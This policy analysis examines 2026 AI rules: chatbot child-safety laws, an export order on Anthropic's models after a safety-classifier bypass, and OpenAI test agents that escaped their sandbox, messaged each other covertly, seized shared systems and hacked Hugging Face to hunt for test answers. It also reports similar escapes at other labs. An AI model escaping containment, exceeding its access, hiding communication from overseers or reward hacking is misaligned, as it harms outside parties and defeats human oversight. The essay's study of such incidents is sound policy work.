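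Whether the GUARD Act would have applied in Raine's case depends on its definition of an AI companion. The Act defines one as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and a chatbot can qualify by engaging with a user's "emotional disclosures". ChatGPT is a general assistant, which Raine first used for schoolwork, and a court might or might not find that it fits this definition. As with Britain's dog types, a definition broad enough to include ChatGPT would also restrict harmless uses such as homework help. McQue reports that companies are pressing states to exempt some of their key products.

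Age limits leave adults exposed. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. An age limit would not protect him, and a teenager who turns 18 would get access to the same product with the same faults.

How much this objection matters depends on the share of the harm that falls on minors, which nobody has measured well. If minors suffer a fifth of the harm and an age check keeps out 70% of them, the limit removes at most 14% of the total. A repair to the chatbot that reduced harm by 14% for all users would do as much good without excluding anyone. Supporters of the age limit can answer that the law should give more weight to children and that nobody can order a repair that engineers don't yet know how to make. Both points are fair, but they support an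 age limit alongside work on the chatbot's design, not in place of it.

An age limit also cuts children off from useful tools. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, makes this objection to blanket bans and age verification, argues that both ideas were taken from social media, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The article comes from a technology policy think tank, but its focus on documented harms is sound.

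### Rules for the conversation itself

Adam's Law acts on more of the likely causes than the other two. Its one-hour session limit reduces the number of replies in a conversation, which lowers the chance that one of them is harmful. Parents can change the limit, and a child can start another session, up to a total of two hours a day. No study supports one hour in particular, but a limit that ends the conversation is stronger than a reminder that a child can ignore.

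The law's rules on memory come even closer to addressing the problem that OpenAI admitted. Chatbots that draw on earlier conversations can carry a dangerous topic from one day to the next, even with a session limit. Memory must be off by default for children. Companies may turn it on for users aged 16 and 17 only if they have effective controls against the "degradation" of their safety measures, such as stopping the chatbot from resuming risky topics. Raine was 16, so the exception covers users his age, and when memory is on, their protection depends on whether those controls work.

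Other provisions require companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from praising a child excessively, simulating romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or discouraging a child from talking to a suitable adult. These provisions match the families' allegations and research findings about training, but they are hard to enforce because "reasonable measures" and "excessive" are open to dispute. An inspector can confirm in a minute that a notice appears on the screen, but needs hundreds of long test conversations to find out whether a chatbot becomes more flattering over time.

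If a company determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the law requires it to either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer a direct connection to a crisis line. Offering the crisis line is enough to satisfy this provision, although Lecher's article says companies will have to alert parents. A direct connection is better than a phone number on a screen, but the child still has to choose to use it, and the law does not require a human at the company to take over.

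The legislature weakened several of these provisions before the final vote. According to the committee's analysis, the late June version of the bill would have required yearly audits and a notice to linked parents within 12 hours of any substantial risk of harm. The final version requires audits every two years and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032, which could spare the makers of specialised companion apps. Gizmodo reports that a late amendment also narrowed the situations in which families can sue. OpenAI announced its support shortly before the bill passed.

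SB 1119 also seems to leave a six-month gap between repealing some protections for children and replacing them. It repeals the parts of SB 243 that apply only to known minors, including the three-hour reminder and the ban on sexually explicit images. The repeal has no date of its own, so on California's usual timetable it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties do not begin until 1 July. Between those dates, California's companion chatbot laws would protect children less than they do now, although the suicide protocol for all users stays in force.

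## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards. The order helped get the weakness repaired, but it restricted access by nationality, which had no part in causing the weakness.

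### From Mythos to Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic released the first version of Mythos, which could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. The company thought the model was too dangerous for the public. It first gave access to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). About 40 more companies then got access. The government later approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic subsequently told officials that it had added about 50 others.

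Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this kind of access a couple of weeks before imposing them. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn access without needing to be threatened. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

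On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. It told agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests.

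Within two days, the Amazon researchers had bypassed those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about this on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

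On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence "until further notice" before any foreign person anywhere could have access, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

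Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

### What nationality had to do with it

The order responded to a reported weakness that had caused no known harm. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a worrying bypass that had led to a harmful result. The order restricted foreigners' access, but a bypass works equally well for an American. Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries, so most of the people the order newly shut out were citizens of friendly or neutral countries, including some of Anthropic's own staff.

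As written, the order would not have prevented the incident, even if it had been in force on 9 June and Anthropic had been able to check every user's passport. Fable would still have gone on sale to Americans with the same weakness, and Amazon could have assigned American researchers to find it. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users had little need for a bypass because Anthropic had deliberately given it fewer safeguards.

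Nationality was relevant to a different problem. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the administration's reported motives. If officials feared that a company with Chinese ties could use Mythos, limiting foreign access was an obvious remedy. In Kingdon's terms, officials had prepared export controls as a proposal for one problem and attached them to another when the Amazon report gave them the opportunity.

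### The order as pressure

Lutnick apparently wanted the models taken offline, which was more than the letter required. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him that night and said the company would in effect have to shut them down, and Lutnick replied that that was the goal. By that account, the wording about foreigners was a way to get the models switched off until Anthropic fixed the problem.

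The order mostly worked as a way to put pressure on Anthropic. Senior engineers from the company were in Washington by 14 June. They argued that they had already resolved the problem, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, told them that the changes were not good enough, and Anthropic then made more. Its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The two accounts can both be true, but neither includes the standard that the safeguards had to meet.

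Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have made the repair without the order. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic updates its classifiers anyway, so the order may only have led to an earlier, stricter repair.

The pressure also depended on Anthropic not knowing its users' nationalities. If it had known them, it could have obeyed the letter and kept serving Americans without fixing the bypass. A developer that checks identity documents could do this next time.

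Blocking one technique does little about the next one, like blocking the exact words that the criminal used in the hospital example. The wider promises Anthropic made when the order ended may matter more. It agreed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to report serious bypasses quickly. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it also began drafting a shared scale for grading bypasses by four criteria:

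- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

A scale like this addresses the actual dispute of 12 June, which was about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic thought it was minor, officials thought it threatened national security, and they had no agreed way to settle the question. But the scale comes from companies that would rather not have their models recalled, so the government would need to test the scores itself.

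### The experts' letter

On 14 June, a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatures, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* later put the number at nearly 150. The signatories argued that the bypass exposed only defensive abilities, which people could also get from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. They concluded that removing Fable and Mythos would hurt the people repairing software and leave attackers with plenty of alternatives.

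Katie Moussouris, who signed the letter, had better evidence than most because Anthropic had shown her the Amazon paper. She runs Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. She concluded that the behaviour it described was ordinary defensive work, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at defence.

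Moussouris also pointed to a precedent from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report software flaws and respond to break-ins. She was one of the American experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for them.

Anthropic's later tests support the claim about other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone can test some of the models it used. Moussouris was partly wrong about the repair, since the new classifier does block the technique, but she was right about its drawback, because it also interrupts more legitimate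 work.

Some people who did not side with the government also criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the order, complained that some signatories had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and were now playing down its abilities. Zack Korman, a founder of an AI security company, said the letter contradicted itself. Its arguments are in tension because the more these models outperform others at finding flaws, the more defenders lost when the models went offline, but also the more reason officials had to worry.

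Stamos told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, that Fable could show how a single flaw might be exploited, but only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully automated attacks. On this view, the bypass helped attackers little, and defenders were hurt mainly by losing Mythos. But as Korman noted, most defenders had never had access to Mythos. Some American partners lost it for two weeks, and the remaining partners for longer. The general public lost a heavily restricted model for less than three weeks.

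### The government's case

Officials had to decide within a day, based on a report from Amazon. They had good reason to trust it, because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a scandal. Anthropic had also said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards, and one team had bypassed those safeguards within two days of the release.

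Comparisons with weaker models do not fully answer this concern. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. Officials were worried about what the safeguards were holding back, and they could learn little about that from the few flaws Amazon had found. A small gap in safeguards is more alarming when the model behind them is more dangerous, even if nothing harmful has got through yet.

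Anthropic replies that its classifiers leave a wide margin by deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless, so a minor bypass can succeed without reaching anything dangerous. Thousands of hours of testing before the release had not produced a universal bypass, one that would unlock a whole range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic says somebody will probably find one eventually. On 12 June, officials could not be sure that Amazon's technique would stay as narrow as it looked.

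Speed mattered because the two possible mistakes were so different. The government could restore access to a closed model within weeks, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. The break-even formula from the airport case shows how far this argument goes. In an invented example, the shutdown costs $500 million and a major attack would cost $50 billion. If the shutdown would certainly stop an attack that relied on the bypass, it pays for itself when the chance of such an attack is at least 1%:

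p = $0.5 billion ÷ ($50 billion × 1) = 0.01

If nine out of ten attackers could switch to another model, r falls to 0.1 and the required chance rises to 10%. Evidence about other models therefore matters a great deal, even to an official who is rightly afraid of a rare disaster. Anthropic had compared the reported abilities with GPT-5.5 by the evening of 12 June. The government could reasonably distrust the company's word, but it could check the comparison quickly, and the result was directly relevant to how long the shutdown should last.

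Officials also say they tried persuasion first. In a Politico interview quoted by IAPP, a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and not on a phone call. Anthropic complains that it received a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. That is a fair criticism of the procedure, but it does not show that officials were wrong to want the model withdrawn while they investigated.

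### Why the order was about exports

The scheme in the executive order of 2 June was voluntary, so the order gave the government no power to withdraw a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except private, one-off orders like the export order against Anthropic's models.

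The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect immediately. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export", which is how a fault in a classifier came to affect Anthropic's foreign engineers. Export law can only restrict who receives something, not order a company to repair its safeguards, so officials described their demand as a restriction on recipients.

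The order also fit export law poorly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that one of the two provisions in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the order applied to foreigners from every country. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

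Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a developer does not release its technology when a user sends a prompt and gets a reply, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. The government could answer that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on many of its replies. The essay finds this unconvincing because export rules do not treat a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards to its source code. It also finds that sanctions law and emergency powers over communications technology fit no better, which strengthens the government's claim that it had few alternatives.

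Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and calls the legal basis plausible. He thinks the law fits a model's weights best. But controlling the weights would have been the least useful option, because users of a closed model never receive them. The control would mainly affect foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

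Officials who choose a measure because they have the legal power to impose it also risk having a court strike it down for reasons unrelated to safety. On 23 June, an American company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. If the company had won quickly, Fable could have returned with the bypass still open. A law that let officials suspend a model for inadequate safeguards would have avoided this problem and required them to explain what was inadequate.

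### A temporary order and a lasting law

The order's poor targeting did limited damage because the order didn't last long. Lutnick narrowed it after two weeks, and the government ended it once officials were satisfied with the repair. The rule requiring passengers to remove their shoes at American airports lasted 19 years. In an emergency, a crude measure that officials can withdraw in days is often better than a careful one that takes a year to write.

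The words "until further notice" did not guarantee a quick end to the order, and its influence has outlasted it. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was holding back the general release of GPT-5.6 and discussing it with officials every day. A person familiar with the matter told Axios on 13 June that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Such a regime has no published standard and no route of appeal, and the department did not have other agencies review the June order.

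Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want Congress to replace improvised orders with a proper legal process. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. The wording of such a law would matter more than that of the June letter did. If Congress made the letter permanent, developers would have to keep checking nationality, and a company that did so could still sell a model with weak safeguards to Americans.

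## The Hugging Face breach and the rules for AI developers

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the answers to the test. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents over the next two months. Few AI rules covered such events, because most apply to released products. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on how they control their own models. The accord addresses the causes of the breach better than most of the bills in Congress, but nobody can enforce it.

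### From the first warning to disclosure

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models worked as agents, meaning they used software tools and took many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep them away from the internet and the company's other systems. But the agents could use an internal service that supplied software packages, and many other test and training runs used the same service.

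Two models took part. Most of the activity came from the prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model running with reduced safeguards. The warnings began two months before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get around the internet block and began leaving messages for one another on the shared service | |
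| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | An alert led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | OpenAI found the takeover, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests |
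| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the test, find the link to Hugging Face and inform the company |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models. According to OpenAI, the agents also downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the attack after the safeguards of other leading models blocked the work.

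The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the break-in. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its investigators knew an attacker had taken them.

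OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. The long delays came earlier. The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them came eleven days later. An OpenAI team had first seen agents getting online without permission nearly eight weeks before that alert.

### Why the agents got out

Security flaws that let the agents out of the sandbox and into Hugging Face were the proximate cause of the breach, but not the root cause. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about, and two days later the agents got out through a different one. A company that patches flaws one at a time while capable agents search for the next one can expect more incidents of this kind.

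Agents in separate tests could also exchange messages, tools and stolen credentials, because many runs shared one service and the same login details for it. OpenAI concluded that it should never rely fully on any single control and that its controls should work independently of one another. Some contributing causes lay outside OpenAI, and a rule for AI developers would not have changed them. Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face's own systems had flaws, which it has since fixed, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

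OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the test. This was reasonable, because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to. But OpenAI says the systems that monitor its commercial models would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. A developer can let a model use its full abilities inside the sandbox while a separate system watches for attempts to leave it. OpenAI now plans to do more of this by monitoring the models' written reasoning.

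The missed warnings are harder to excuse. On 27 June, responders knew that agents in the ExploitGym test were sending one another messages and using the shared service to reach other parts of the network, but they let the test continue. A week later, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not understand the importance of the messages, although another team had noticed them in May. Under NASA's handbook on accident investigation, these were failures of supervision and organisation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, better alarms alone would not have been enough.

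Finally, the agents pursued their task past the limits their developers had set. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was trying to get a better score. Researchers call this reward hacking, achieving a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and OpenAI describes it as a common problem in training and testing. OpenAI had trained the prototype for persistence, which is useful in an agent but can also make it keep looking for a way around a barrier.

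Part of that training took place while the agents could still send messages and get online through the shared service. The prototype may have learned then that looking for such routes works. OpenAI's report notes the overlap in time but does not show that the overlap caused the later behaviour. If it did, the failure to act in May helped create the problem and also left it undetected.

### The same failure at other companies

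*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has disclosed a similar incident, and CNN reported in August that the Meta model had hacked another company. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

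The direct causes differed. OpenAI's agents broke through barriers meant to contain them. In September, Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic still partly blamed the models, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

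Stronger barriers would help with the failure at OpenAI, and checking network connections before each test would help with the one at Anthropic. In both cases, a developer was testing the hacking skills of a powerful model that could reach real systems, and the model kept going after it had left the test. A rule can address this shared risk without naming any particular flaw.

Incidents at four leading developers make it hard to treat the Hugging Face breach as a fluke. But these disclosures do not show how often such escapes happen, because nobody has published the number of comparable tests, and a company that monitors its tests badly will find fewer escapes.

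### The gap around internal use

Internal use means a developer running its own models, including in tests, before or without releasing them publicly. It can be riskier than public use because the models may be newer, have fewer safeguards and run close to the company's own systems. Yet the rules mostly apply only after release. The EU's AI Act, for example, generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

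President Trump's voluntary executive order of 2 June had the same limitation. Its period for government review of a new model depended on when the developer planned to release the model "to other trusted partners". The law firm Jones Walker points out that the order did not define these partners, so developers largely controlled when the review period started. The period might never have started for a prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used.

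California's SB 53 goes further because it covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Lawyers could disagree about whether agents that leave one another messages on a package server are deceiving anyone. No federal AI law required OpenAI to report what it had seen in May and June.

Hacking laws apply whether or not a company has released its model, but they usually depend on intent. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the break-in, and The Record quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". A prosecutor would therefore struggle to prosecute the breach like an ordinary break-in. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, but only after it had been harmed.

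### What the bills would have changed

Several bills were ready within days of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. That same day, Sen. Warner's office (2026) announced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is time-stamped the next morning. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the breach as an example of the danger.

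The first two bills almost certainly existed before the news broke. That fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, but it does not show whether the bills suit this problem.

| Proposal | Cause it would act on | Would it have prevented the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release (Secure AI Development Act) | None of the main ones | No |
| Mandatory incident reports (FRONTIER Act) | Missed warnings | Only if the early warnings had counted as incidents |
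| Audits that cover development (FRONTIER Act) | Weak isolation and poor follow-up | Possibly |
| Kill switch (AI Kill Switch Act) | Slow shutdown | Probably not |

**Testing before release.** A July bill text from Sen. Warner's office includes a testing section whose title refers to testing models "prior to public release". The bill's definition of a frontier model depends on what the model can do, so it could easily have covered OpenAI's prototype. But OpenAI did not intend to release the prototype, so a test tied to release would never have been required. Supporters can rightly say that such testing protects the public from released models, but this incident involved a different risk.

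More testing could make escapes more common, because the agent escaped during a test of hacking ability. If a law doubles the number of such tests without changing the test environments, agents get roughly twice as many opportunities to escape. The share of risk that the law removes, r in the benefit formula, would then be negative for this route to harm. Independent testers would do more good if they also attacked the sandbox to see whether it holds.

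The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and most types of event it covers would count even if they caused no harm. Rep. Erin Houchin, quoted by Rep. Trahan's office, said the breakout was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

OpenAI found the takeover of its shared service on 5 July, so a report sent at the 72-hour limit would have reached the government on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. To intervene before the breach, officials would have had to read the report, understand it and call OpenAI almost at once. A report on the unauthorised internet access that a team noticed around 26 May would have given them about six weeks. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise that access as a reportable incident, and the company's leaders did not understand its importance until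 much later.

Reporting has a better chance of preventing the next incident at another company. If OpenAI had told the government about its agents' behaviour in May, officials could have warned Anthropic, Meta and Google to check their own test environments. The Secure AI Development Act would also create a voluntary reporting system, but a company could then keep quiet about an embarrassing near miss that others could learn from.

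The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to have the technical means to rein in their models. OpenAI could already do that. It stopped the ExploitGym tests soon after it began investigating the alert of 19 July. It could have stopped them on 27 June, but its staff did not think it necessary.

A requirement that developers be able to switch off a model completely would have helped somewhat with the clean-up, because a developer must know where every copy is running in order to switch them all off. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype only on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another saved version from the same family of models. The same knowledge would be useful in a worse incident, in which agents try to keep themselves running.

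The FRONTIER Act comes closest to setting rules for internal use, because it covers the development of models as well as their deployment. According to *What They're Saying* from Rep. Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits. An auditor who examined OpenAI's test environment in the spring could have asked why so many runs shared one service and who had the authority to stop a test. Auditors can miss such things, especially if they mainly read documents. The bill would also require government auditors to report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they check.

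### 29 September 2026

Senate negotiators were working on a bipartisan bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models, overridden state AI laws, and given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The duty of care is the provision most relevant to the breach, provided it applied to what companies do with their models before release.

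In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had nearly lost its chance to pass anything before the midterm elections on 3 November. The same week, the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a kill-switch bill that the Republican John Kennedy had tried to advance by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). By the morning of 29 September, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

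Later that day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would require safety reviews. He too used unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (cited in Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). His objection blocked the bill, which might have had a majority, and the Senate then left Washington. A safety review would have helped with the July breach only if it had covered models in internal use.

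Also on 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration now uses for AI in general. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that it sets out for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
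2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord contained no dates, but a White House task force agreed on some deadlines with the companies on 3 December. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the task force is under the Director of National Intelligence. The companies are to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports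 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

Under these deadlines, each company will choose its auditor a month before anyone has settled the minimum standards for what auditors must check. The auditors could use that month to help write good standards, but companies could also pick auditors they expect to be lenient.

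### The accord and the two tests

OpenAI already had some of what the accord requires when the breach happened. It had a sandbox and monitoring tools, and its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review afterwards, according to OpenAI (2026). The internal checking team is the safeguard most likely to have made a difference, because its job is to make sure known problems are fixed. A team with enough authority could have reported the May observation to the company's leaders, or overruled the on-call staff on 27 June. An outside auditor making annual visits would probably have missed those weeks.

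The accord would therefore have prevented the breach only if OpenAI had followed it closely and given the internal team real power. That is a lot to expect of a voluntary promise. Staff who want the results of a test have a reason to let it continue, and the accord gives no one outside the company the power to stop it.

The accord does better on the risk test. Its wording about models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways describes the July breach almost exactly, and Mascellino links this wording to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it can apply to a prototype that is never sold. It relies on a company's control over its own models, which is close to the causes of the breach.

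The layers also help more when they are independent. Suppose each of the four has an even chance of catching a dangerous failure. If they work independently, all four miss it one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. If the team, the auditor and the board committee rely entirely on the internal controls for information, they miss every failure that the controls miss, so the chance of missing it is 50%. Real companies will fall somewhere in between. An auditor who runs tests in the sandbox, rather than just reading the company's summaries, moves a company towards the lower figure.

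Enforcement is the accord's main weakness. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

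### What its defenders say

One advantage of the accord is that companies signed it quickly, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, while the Senate could not agree on a text. Even if the accord is flawed, it starts in December and may reduce more risk over the next year than a good law that Congress passes in 2028. Developers also know their test environments better than officials do, and they can change a control the day they find a weakness. OpenAI tightened its test environment after the breach without waiting for a law, although it said this would slow its research.

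Basu reports that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that safety earns trust and does not conflict with innovation. He is partly right, because customers are unlikely to want agents from a company whose agents break into other companies. But an escape mainly harms outsiders such as Hugging Face, while slower tests delay only the developer. In a close race, a company that follows the accord strictly also risks falling behind one that does not. Rules with penalties exist partly to solve this problem.

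Defenders can add that voluntary terms often acquire some force. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) said that the arrangements in the June executive order could become what everyone expects a company to do. A judge in a negligence case might also ask why a developer had not followed terms its own chief executive had signed. The government can also put pressure on companies, as it did in June with the export order against Anthropic, but companies cannot easily plan their tests around the threat of another such order.

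The accord leaves room for later "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". How good a start it is depends on whether the companies share the auditors' findings with outsiders. If they don't, outsiders can confirm that each company has hired an auditor, but not whether its sandbox is secure.

### Good aim and little force

When a rule has a good target but is weak, the remedy is to strengthen it rather than change its target. In the earlier invented example comparing an open-weight rule with a testing rule, failures in developers' own tests cause 60 units of expected harm a year. Suppose the accord's controls would prevent half of this harm if every company followed them fully, but companies do only 40% of what they promised. The accord then prevents 12 units a year. If Congress wrote the same controls into law, with inspectors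 and fines, and compliance rose to 90%, they would prevent 27.

| | Harm removed with full compliance | Compliance | Units saved, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | 50% | 40% | 12 |
| Same controls as binding law | 50% | 90% | 27 |
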